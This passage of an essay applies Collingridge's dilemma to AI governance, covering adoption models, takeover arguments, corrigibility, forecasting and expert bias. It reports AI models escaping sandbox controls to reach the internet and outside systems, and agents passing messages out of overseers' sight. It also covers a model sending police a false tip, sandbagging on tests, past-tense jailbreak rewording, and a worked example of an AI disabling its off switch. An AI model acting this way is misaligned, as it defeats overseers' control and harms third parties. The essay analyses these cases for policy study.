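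*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning over time. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The firm learns at least as much as the regulator, and it may ignore some of the harm to society or capture more than its share of the gains.

The recommended policy is a cap on the scale of the technology, which the regulator adjusts as new information arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the scale society would choose if it controlled the technology and knew only what the regulator knows. In the constructed example, if the passage of time reveals whether the technology is harmful, the regulator sets the cap at zero in the first period and removes it in the second if the technology proves harmless.

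They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm has learned in private. The regulator also has no reason to reward or punish a firm that stays below the cap. Such a firm is more willing to take risks than society is, so if it slows down because it expects to learn something, society should welcome the delay. Unlike the alternatives that offer the same guarantee, the cap is a policy the regulator will still want to keep as events unfold.

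The proof doesn't establish where the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was, with hindsight, premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. That outcome supports Gans's view that use brings knowledge, but it is weak evidence about whether a pause was reasonable at the time, because a technology with a 30 per cent chance of doing harm will probably turn out to be harmless.

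Time can also be valuable because researchers use it to make a technology safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) models an AI company with a ceiling on its monthly risk of losing control of AI and a limit on how far it may fall behind its normal schedule, so that a rival does not overtake the company. The company divides its computing power among customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research.

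In the main scenario, safety research has to cut the risk from the final model by a factor of about 57, or nearly six halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all the company's computing power goes to safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. Development can take at most 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than about 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can achieve the required cut in risk within the permitted delay.

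The company can do the safety research first and catch up on some of its other work later, because its computing power doubles every six months. If it starts that other work a year late, it has four times as much computing power, so it can do the work it had originally planned with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. In the scenario, a version of this policy lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent and reduces the value of five years' services to customers by 13 per cent.

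These results are only as reliable as the figure for the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Li Gan based it on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model does show that the value of a pause depends on how much progress researchers make during it. If they make little, existing AI systems continue to pose a risk and the next ones are hardly any safer.

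### When withdrawal costs more as use spreads

Most of these models leave out entrenchment. Gans treats adoption as either fully reversible or fully irreversible. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a sector that has switched has an even chance of being stuck with the new technology, however many other sectors have switched. Koh and Sanguanmoo come closest to including entrenchment, in an extension where harm may be harder to mitigate when the technology operates at a larger scale.

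Gans does describe the problem in prose. He writes that by the time AI's harms appear, the leading design may have advanced so far that switching to another is difficult or impossible. He proposes funding a variety of designs early on, much as Croy did for computers in education. The difficulty of switching late is the control horn of the Collingridge dilemma, but Gans, Acemoglu and Lensman, and Koh and Sanguanmoo do not cite Collingridge. Bova and colleagues do name the dilemma in their model of an AI race.

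The constructed example changes considerably if *K* rises with adoption. Suppose knowledge comes only from use, and withdrawal costs 18 after full adoption and proportionately less after partial adoption. Immediate full adoption is then worth 5 − 0.3 × 18 = −0.4, so a society that could choose only between full adoption and no adoption would not adopt.

But it could start with a trial at a tenth of full scale. If the trial is certain to reveal any harm, it costs 0.2 on average in the first period, plus a 30 per cent chance of paying 1.8 to withdraw. The society then adopts fully if the technology is harmless. The whole plan is worth

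−0.2 − 0.54 + 7 = 6.26

which is nearly as good as learning for free.

Small trials are much less useful if they reveal little. Under Gans's assumption that the chance of discovering harm equals the share *x* of full scale, a trial followed by full adoption if no harm appears is worth

7*x* − 2 − 5.4*x*²

The best trial is then at about 65 per cent of full scale, and it is worth only 0.27. A trial below about 22 per cent would not justify going further even if it turned up no bad news. Fisher and Hanemann asked how much development is needed before people learn anything, and in this example a trial is worth either 6.26 or almost nothing depending on the answer. A pilot in one hospital may show that an AI system misreads scans, but not what happens when every hospital has stopped training radiologists.

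Firms face a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI, test it in a pilot or wait, and finds that rapid progress makes AI more valuable but also gives the firm more reason to delay commitments it can't reverse. In the meantime, the firm can learn about its own costs and benefits from a pilot, but it learns little about harm that appears only when many firms adopt AI.

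*K* may also rise during the wait for evidence. Suppose withdrawal would cost 12 today, which makes full adoption worth 1.4. If other firms build around the technology before the harm appears and *K* reaches 24, full adoption is worth −2.2 instead. A planner therefore has to forecast what withdrawal will cost when the evidence arrives. For example, the cost of removing lead from petrol in 1925 would have been a very poor guide to the cost in 1979.

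The same difficulty affects arguments for waiting to regulate. *The Value of Waiting*, an article from the American think tank AEI, uses option value to argue that governments should often wait to see where problems arise before they pass AI laws. Option value does apply to laws that are hard to repeal, but as with radical optionality, AI may become entrenched in the meantime. Whether it is more valuable to delay the law or the technology depends on which would be harder to reverse.

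### More than one decision-maker

Gans, like Acemoglu and Lensman, works out what a single planner should do. With several countries, the incentives can favour either adopting or waiting. If one country adopts a technology whose harm stays at home, its neighbours can learn from the result without taking the risk. In the example, the neighbours get the payoff of 7 from waiting, while the adopter gets only 5 − 0.3*K*, so each country would like another to go first. Gans notes that countries may therefore experiment too little.

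If the harm crosses borders, a country can do worse by waiting than by adopting. Suppose that once either of two countries adopts the technology, both face the same possible harm of 40. A country that waits while its rival adopts expects to lose 12 in the first period. If it adopts too, it expects to lose only 2, because it also gets the yield of 10. Both countries may therefore adopt, even though each would prefer that both wait.

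*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to a race for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In its model, countries don't slow down when the risk of catastrophe is greater, because a country that waits expects either to lose power to a successful rival or to suffer from the rival's failure. The paper contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which safe development can be stable if the harm from misalignment would outweigh the advantage of being first.

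### When nobody knows the odds

The planner in the constructed example knows that the chance of harm is 30 per cent. Collingridge would have said that nobody can know this about a young technology. But a rough judgement may be enough, as with the power stations, because the choice depends only on whether the chance is above or below a threshold, which here depends on *K*.

| Cost of withdrawal | If knowledge comes with time, wait if the chance of harm is above | If knowledge comes only from use, adopt now if it is below |
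|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 40% |
| 10 | 20% | 33% |
| 30 or more | 14% | 25% |

Early adoption is reasonable over a wider range of probabilities when withdrawal is easy, so a planner who can keep *K* low has less need for an exact estimate. But the table applies only if the planner has thought of the harm and knows roughly how large it would be.

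## When one mistake may be final

Collingridge's advice assumes that people survive their mistakes and can learn from them. Leaded petrol harmed children for decades, but governments, chemists and car makers were still there to get rid of it. In a 2002 article, "Existential Risks", the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody gets this chance after a disaster that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, so the approach to such risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error".

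### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, made this the centre of his case against building superhuman AI. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), he argues that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that is capable of killing everyone if its goals are wrong. The argument goes roughly like this:

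1. An AI far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, could stop them from correcting it and eventually kill them.
2. Developers can therefore use trial and error only on AI that is too weak to do this.
3. Methods that keep a weak AI safe may fail on a strong one, which has options the weak one lacked.
4. So the first real test of the methods comes when failure would be final.

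The third step depends on a problem with evidence. An AI that would seize control if it could may behave just like one that never would, as long as neither is able to. Testers can stage a fake opportunity to seize control, but the result is weak evidence if the AI recognises the test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly do.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe thoroughly on the ground, but nobody can reach it to repair it after launch. They argue that fixing earlier failures, however many, may not prepare developers for one they cannot recover from.

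The third step is also the easiest to doubt. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, developers may see a survivable version of a failure shortly before a dangerous one. They could also use earlier systems to monitor the new one. Whether this would work depends on how suddenly dangerous abilities appear, which nobody can safely test.

### Would Collingridge's rule forbid the project?

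A final failure violates Collingridge's requirement that a mistake do little damage before someone corrects it. His other three measures then stop mattering for that mistake, because monitoring cannot help once nobody can act on the results, and a remedy cannot be quick or cheap if nobody can apply it. All four still apply to weaker systems, where developers can find and correct mistakes.

The power-station example also doesn't fit this case, because planners there could pay 200 extra for small units that would limit their losses. Nothing limits the loss after a final failure, so developers can only spend money on making that failure less likely or on postponing the step that risks it.

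Collingridge wanted societies to avoid decisions they could not take in small steps. AI developers already proceed in steps, training one model after another. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan to make these steps more deliberate. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but leaves open where the limit should be and how a developer would pass the check.

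OpenAI proposes to measure progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Equal improvements in perplexity need not bring equal increases in danger. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* explains that a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. A small improvement in prediction might turn a model that fails at a cyberattack into one that succeeds.

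A hypothetical example shows why a good record is only partly reassuring. Suppose developers plan 20 steps, and there is a 50 per cent chance that one of them is critical. Each step is equally likely to be the critical one, so the first has a 2.5 per cent chance. If the first ten steps turn out not to be critical, the chance that a critical step remains falls from 50 to 33 per cent. But the chance that the next step is critical rises from 2.5 to 3.3 per cent, because fewer steps remain.

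If Yudkowsky is right, Collingridge's rule would forbid any step that might be the critical one, but would still allow research on systems that are clearly too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar policy by their own argument, and call for an international agreement to halt the development of more capable AI. Such a halt is fairly easy to correct, since governments can lift it, but lifting it would not help people who had already died of a disease that AI would have helped to cure.

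The rule does not establish whether a critical step exists. Croy's objection is especially awkward here because he would accept slow development once experience had shown what the dangers were, but a final failure provides that experience too late. Anyone who applies the rule to superhuman AI must therefore forecast the kind of failure to expect, if not its details.

### The case for normal technology

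The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work.

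They also expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades, because inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to adopt it all take time. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with a language model. Creating the model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and diffusion is law firms adopting the tool in large numbers.

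Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it only occasionally, so their use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, but people can try a tool without reorganising their workplace around it.

If AI spreads slowly, people have time to find its faults. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and make society resilient, meaning able to withstand harm and recover from it. They think drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They do not try to see further ahead, an attitude Collingridge would have approved of. They observe that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have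 predicted electricity.

Collingridge's work on entrenchment makes slow diffusion less reassuring. Dependence on leaded petrol also grew slowly. People can come to depend on a technology during the same years in which they learn about its effects, so a technology that spreads slowly is easier to correct only if people use the time to keep alternatives available.

Slow diffusion also offers little protection from accidents before release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes one at OpenAI in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, the company's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research system that OpenAI did not plan to release.

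Agents that were supposed to be isolated left one another messages in an internal service for managing software components and used the same service to reach the internet. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and staff began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

OpenAI called this a "warning shot". The incident counts against relying on slow adoption, because it harmed another company even though no customer had adopted the model. But it also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the damage was limited and OpenAI rebuilt its research systems afterwards. Yudkowsky could reply that this was not yet the critical try, because people were able to stop the model. That reply is consistent with his argument, but it also means that no survivable accident could count as evidence against it.

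### Later replies

Thompson revived the dispute in May 2026 with *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, an essay on whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands, is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. The policy fails if one copy gets out or one more developer catches up. Resilience spreads the defences across society, so that if one fails, the others remain in place.

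They acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Resilience requires better ordinary policymaking, while restrictions on a few AI companies are easier to justify. They warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. This is good advice, but it makes their forecast less reassuring, because the forecast depends partly on governments making investments they have so far avoided.

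Another critic, oliviahelens, concedes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But she thinks the main question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. It might, but people can have many chances to correct a technology even if it changes human life profoundly.

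Shared faults are a more direct problem for resilience, because spreading defences across society helps much less if the defences can fail together. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* warns that when many products use the same underlying model, their failures may be connected. A hospital, a bank and a power company might each have a backup, but if all three backups run on the model that has just failed, they could fail too.

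In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view and the superintelligence view as rival worldviews, each of which can seem obviously true to its holders. They were puzzled that interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some people, because one product is weak evidence about the long-term course of AI. One impressive product is weak evidence too, though a long run of unexpectedly fast progress is better evidence.

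A government unsure which worldview is correct can still pay for backup systems, better cyber defence and trained staff, which would help in either case. The worldviews conflict more over steps such as publishing a powerful model's weights, which gives more people defensive tools but cannot be undone.

### Finding and stopping mistakes in 2026

Several incidents show how AI developers perform by Collingridge's measures. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form saying it might have information about the case.

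Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover that its model had sent the tip. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), the company notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police then found the tip in their records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

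Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server or got round restrictions on data. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". In Philadelphia, the impact seems to have been small largely because of an ordinary defence against junk messages, a small example of the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

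Another mistake took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because some transcripts had been overlooked. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while preparing records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI.

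Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is monitoring in Collingridge's sense, and it would have been too expensive to do with human reviewers.

OpenAI found a mistake much faster in September. An agent training on search tasks sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

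| Incident | Time until the developer noticed | Known damage | Stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's unauthorised access, January | At least six months | Access to an outside party's system | The test was long over |
| Claude's false tip, July | More than two months | One false tip in police records | The task was long over |
| OpenAI's agent, September | Up to 15 minutes | Questions sent to an outside chatbot | About two and a half hours after a person began checking |

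OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the servers check its permission and refuse. The delay arises because the servers temporarily store earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse every request.

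The 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order. In September, nearly all the delay came between the start of the human check and the halt, and a faster switch shortens only the part of that time that staff did not spend deciding. OpenAI has addressed some of the deciding time by making jobs stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Neither measure would have helped with the false tip, because the model had finished the task before anyone looked. When a mistake does its damage in one action, the relevant delay is the time it takes to notice, and it is best to block the action beforehand.

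### Halting a job and withdrawing a technology

OpenAI can stop a research job without affecting customers, though its researchers lose some time and perhaps some results. Withdrawing AI from society would require people to find another way of doing everything they use it for. Similarly, Britain could not have given up leaded petrol without changing its cars or refineries.

The company's control also weakens as a model moves out of the laboratory. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages, which are research, use by staff and public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff use a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model behaving well. Public release brings many more users, including some who want the model to do harm. OpenAI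 has separate means of taking public products offline, but using them doesn't help customers who depend on those products.

Published weights are the clearest example of something nobody can withdraw. Meta said in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models more than a billion times. Many of those copies may be unused, and one person may have downloaded several, but a single surviving copy is enough to make more. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* draws a comparison with epidemics, in which closing borders works best before a disease has spread, when people know least about it. Similarly, a developer can best restrict weights before publishing them, when it knows least about their effects.

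Heavy investment makes AI expensive to abandon, but not impossible to recall. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, and the industry's commitments have grown since. Data centres have most of the features that worried Collingridge, including large units, high capital costs and a need for special infrastructure such as power lines. But their owners can run a different model on the same chips, and expect to replace the chips within several years anyway. The investment therefore commits them much more firmly to selling computing power than to any particular AI.

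Dependence on AI in programming is harder to reverse than it looks. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2025 that well over 30 per cent of the code its engineers added involved suggestions from AI, and the practice has spread since then. A company that stopped using AI would still have the code AI had already written, and its programmers would have to maintain software that none of them had written and some had never read. Bergen's distinction between stopping a technology and undoing its results applies here as it did to nuclear waste.

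Safety work has also come to depend on AI. Anthropic used Claude to search for Claude's mistakes, and OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to test whether its barriers hold. Neither company could monitor on anything like this scale without AI. A company that had to withdraw a model it no longer trusted might lose its best means of finding out what the model had done.

A society could overcome the dependence on capital and code at some cost, as the United States eventually did with lead, but the published weights would remain available. This suggests that governments should judge publishing a very capable model's weights more strictly than selling access to the model, even if both look equally safe at the time.

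### Two meanings of "corrigible"

AI safety researchers use Collingridge's word "corrigible" in their own sense. In "Corrigibility" (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent would normally have reasons to resist. It must let its programmers change it or switch it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair broken safety mechanisms, or at least report them, and make sure any new systems it builds can be corrected too.

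An AI might resist being switched off because that would stop it from achieving its goal. Suppose the outcome has a value of 10 if the AI keeps running and 0 if someone switches it off, and there is a 40 per cent chance that someone will. Leaving the off switch alone has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, while disabling it has a value of 10. An AI that only maximises this value will disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death or dislike of people.

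One proposed remedy is to give the AI a score of 10 when someone switches it off, the same score it expects if it keeps running. The AI then has no reason to disable the switch, but it also has no reason to maintain it. If the switch breaks and fixing it would lower the AI's score by 0.1, the AI will leave it broken. Soares and colleagues analysed a more general version of this remedy, found that it did not meet all their requirements, and left the problem open.

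| | Collingridge | Soares and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is corrigible | A decision | A machine |
| The main obstacle to correction | Cost, delay and other people's dependence | The machine's own incentives |
| The remedy | Choose options whose mistakes are cheap to undo | Design a machine that accepts correction |

"Corrigible" has been an English word for centuries and means "capable of being corrected," so the shared word is no evidence that Soares and colleagues took the idea from Collingridge.

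Using a corrigible AI is not always a corrigible decision. The hospital that let its radiologists go could have an AI that shuts down the moment anyone asks, and still be unable to do without it. By contrast, researchers who run a weak but uncooperative AI on one isolated computer have made a corrigible decision, because they can cut the power.

The two meanings coincide when an AI is capable enough to resist. People can then reverse their decision to use it only if it complies or if they control something it cannot reach. OpenAI's Control Room takes the second approach, because the servers can block a job whether or not the model complies. This will work as long as no model can interfere with the servers, but in July OpenAI's models got past barriers meant to contain them.

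The machine sense of corrigibility also does not specify who should do the correcting. A perfectly corrigible AI could accept correction only from the company that built it and ignore everyone else affected by it, whereas Collingridge wanted much wider public control.

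## Forecasting, expertise and power: what the borrowing left out

Writers on AI seldom mention Collingridge's views on forecasting, experts and political power. He distrusted forecasts, thought experts often shielded favoured technologies from criticism, and wanted people with little power to have more say. People working in AI safety and governance have their own ideas on these subjects, some close to his and some opposed.

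### How recent forecasts fared

AI safety researchers put far more work into forecasting than Collingridge would have advised. They publish forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities and estimates of the probability of catastrophe. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of such forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened.

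| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
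| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd thinks anyone who took the leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

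A government that relied on the researchers' median forecast in December 2024 would have expected to wait almost thirty years for AI to solve a famous open problem, but the wait was 21 months. It might reasonably have put off hiring its own experts for a decade.

Todd's explanation also supports Collingridge's objection to merging different doubts into one probability. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to the older trend. Many of Todd's forecasts were about halfway between the two, and AI stayed on the faster trend. A planner who used the halfway figure would have prepared for a rate of progress that neither trend implied. A Bayesian could fairly reply that the planner should have kept both trends in mind, but ministers often hear only one number.

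Some people did forecast well. Todd counts the scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers had considered extreme, among the most accurate, because events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described. But in 2025 a government had no obvious way to know that it should trust this scenario over the superforecasters. Collingridge's dilemma concerns knowledge good enough to justify control, and a correct forecast does not provide that if nobody can yet tell it apart from the incorrect ones.

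Most of these forecasts were about what AI can do and how much revenue it earns, whereas Collingridge doubted that anyone could foresee a technology's effects on society. The forecasters correctly expected little change in GDP and employment, but that is fairly easy to predict over a year or two. Social effects can take decades to appear, as the harms from cars did.

### Harms that people described in advance

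Defenders of foresight can reply that people described many of AI's harms before the systems existed. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might pursue the purpose its makers had given it rather than the one they wanted. *The Science Fiction Science Method* gives later examples. In 2011 the AI researcher Drew McDermott imagined a robot tempted to break an ethical rule to benefit its owner. About a decade ago, experimenters found that people cooperated less with well-meaning machines than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. When companies later released AI agents that deal with customers, researchers already knew something about how people might treat them.

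Decades of writing about AI risk do weaken the prediction horn of the dilemma. AI researchers had a long list of possible failures to look for, whereas nobody in 1908 had spent decades writing about leaded petrol. Anthropic, for example, searched millions of transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems, a kind of failure that people had imagined long before.

But a regulator who knows what kind of harm is possible also needs to know which systems to restrict and how urgently. A regulator in 2015 could not have learned that from Wiener's warning, which applied to any powerful machine with a goal. People also tend to remember the predictions that came true, and a regulator who had acted on every harm described in fiction and philosophy would have restricted many harmless things. Dean Ball told Wiblin that AI forecasts tend to run to extremes, such as the automation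 of everything, and that the risks people meet along the way are probably more realistic.

AI safety researchers were therefore right to reject Collingridge's bluntest claim, that people cannot foresee the need for change (page 11 of his book). His claim that they know too little to *warrant* control (page 19) is much harder to dismiss. Yandell Henderson foresaw the harm from leaded petrol in 1925 but lost the argument because he lacked proof.

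### Testing models instead of predicting them

Tests of a model's abilities might supply that proof. A developer who tests a finished model for skill at cyberattacks no longer has to predict that skill, and can still easily change or withhold the model. Capability tests are probably AI safety's best answer to the prediction horn of the dilemma.

Tests work less well when harm depends on how people use the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a medical study that sampled more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Some tests use multiple-choice questions, which models can answer by taking shortcuts. In some experiments, models have also done worse when being tested than in other settings, a pattern called sandbagging. Researchers also got around safety training by rewording harmful requests in the past tense, which the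 original testers had apparently not thought to try.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* cites a study that found many safety tests mainly reflected a model's general ability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after only making its model more capable.

Even a perfect test of a model would not show whether hospitals will stop training radiologists. Testers also look for harms already on a list, whereas Collingridge wanted monitoring to find unexpected ones.

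Some AI writers share Collingridge's distrust of forecasts but draw a different conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their book *AI Snake Oil*, say it is meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence, because nobody has past data to check the estimate against. They also argue against precaution. Collingridge thought that people who cannot forecast should choose technologies they can easily change, which is a form of precaution that doesn't require estimating the probability of disaster.

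### Dogmatism and the Kehoe problem

The leaders of AI companies forecast more accurately than most others, perhaps partly because they see models before anyone else does. They also have a financial interest in persuading investors that progress is fast. Governments therefore rely on advice from people with a stake in the technology, a problem Collingridge discussed at length.

Collingridge used "dogmatism" for the ways in which people committed to an entrenched technology avoid criticism of it. Genus and Stirling explain that he expected dogmatism to flourish where scrutiny was secret, superficial or not independent. He thought scientific experts tended to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the large organisations that commissioned their work.

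He also described how ordinary administrative rules make experts' bias hard to discover. Some interests can pay for much more expertise than others. Official secrecy protects important facts from criticism. A few experts may also dominate a field, a situation Genus and Stirling call the "Kehoe" problem.

Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, and also the medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive for petrol. He found lead in Mexican villagers who lived far from heavy traffic and concluded that some lead in the body was natural, but the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery. His findings became the basis for a safe exposure limit that was wrong, and for decades hardly any independent researchers were in a position to correct it.

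AI has no single authority like Kehoe. Yudkowsky, Bengio, and Narayanan and Kapoor all have large audiences and disagree about most major questions. But a few companies hold much of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outsiders cannot repeat the work, and that companies have more capable models than the public can use. A mistaken result from one of these companies could persist, as Kehoe's did, because nobody else can run the experiment.

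Funding and secrecy are easier to document. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. The paper also cites research which found that most of the academic computer scientists studied had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. Its example of secrecy is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Companies also have a legal reason not to put dangers in writing, since lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about one can help the other side in court.

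The comparison with lead is limited because Kehoe reassured people about his employer's product, while many experts at AI companies warn that theirs could be catastrophic. Such warnings may be sincere and still help the company by making its products seem powerful or by encouraging rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. Nobody can tell the experts' motives from their advice alone, but Collingridge's approach doesn't require this, because independent critics with enough money and access can check what the experts say.

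### How much evidence to demand

People with an interest in delay can also influence how much evidence governments demand before acting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* describes a "deny and delay" strategy that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They paid for research that cast doubt on the harm, then said it was too soon to act. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

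The paper finds similar language in recent arguments about AI. It criticises a 2024 article that called for AI policy based on science and evidence for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors had ties to AI businesses. The article later added that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. But a tie to industry does not determine what an expert will recommend. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, went on to co-lead the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, which favoured more disclosure by developers and accepted simulations and historical cases as evidence.

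*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* ties the evidence a rule needs to whether it limits what developers may do (substantive regulation) or how they do it (process regulation). In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while mandatory nutrition labels are process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce labels sooner, because they help people find out whether a ban is needed.

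Collingridge's theory supports this distinction, since a mistaken reporting duty usually does little damage and is fairly easy to repeal. The paper lists 15 process rules that governments could adopt. Most concern information, but one would require developers to document whether they have a way to shut down the systems they control. According to the paper, only the European Union, out of seven jurisdictions, had even a partial duty of this kind in force in February 2025. A developer with no shutdown procedure could comply by saying so, though few would want to publish that.

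### Why experts should disagree

Collingridge wanted institutions that "can accommodate the fact that experts can be expected to disagree" (1980, p. 191), rather than ones that depend on finding neutral experts. He saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates for a policy. This follows from Popper's influence on him, because the people most likely to find faults in an argument are those who want it to fail. Genus and Stirling add, citing later work, that advocacy is acceptable only while scientists keep to the norms of their profession.

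The history of tobacco seems to count against Collingridge. Cigarette companies profited from every year that scientists appeared to disagree, and they could easily have delayed a government that welcomed disagreement. But the two sides were very unequally funded, one of the faults he complained about. A government can also act before the experts agree, provided it chooses a measure it can reverse. Open disagreement is then much less dangerous, because companies can't gain years of unrestricted sales by prolonging it.

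AI governance has put more effort into agreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that the conference lead this effort. Officials who cannot judge technical disputes would find a consensus useful. But technology companies contribute many of the papers at NeurIPS, and Kehoe's limit for lead was also accepted for decades. A consensus statement would be safer if it included the strongest objections and named who made them.

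Writers on AI have come to share Collingridge's suspicion of experts who are not independent, partly by drawing on the history of tobacco and climate change. They have been slower to adopt his view that governments should expect disagreement and make use of it.

### Racing, and a lawsuit over slowing down

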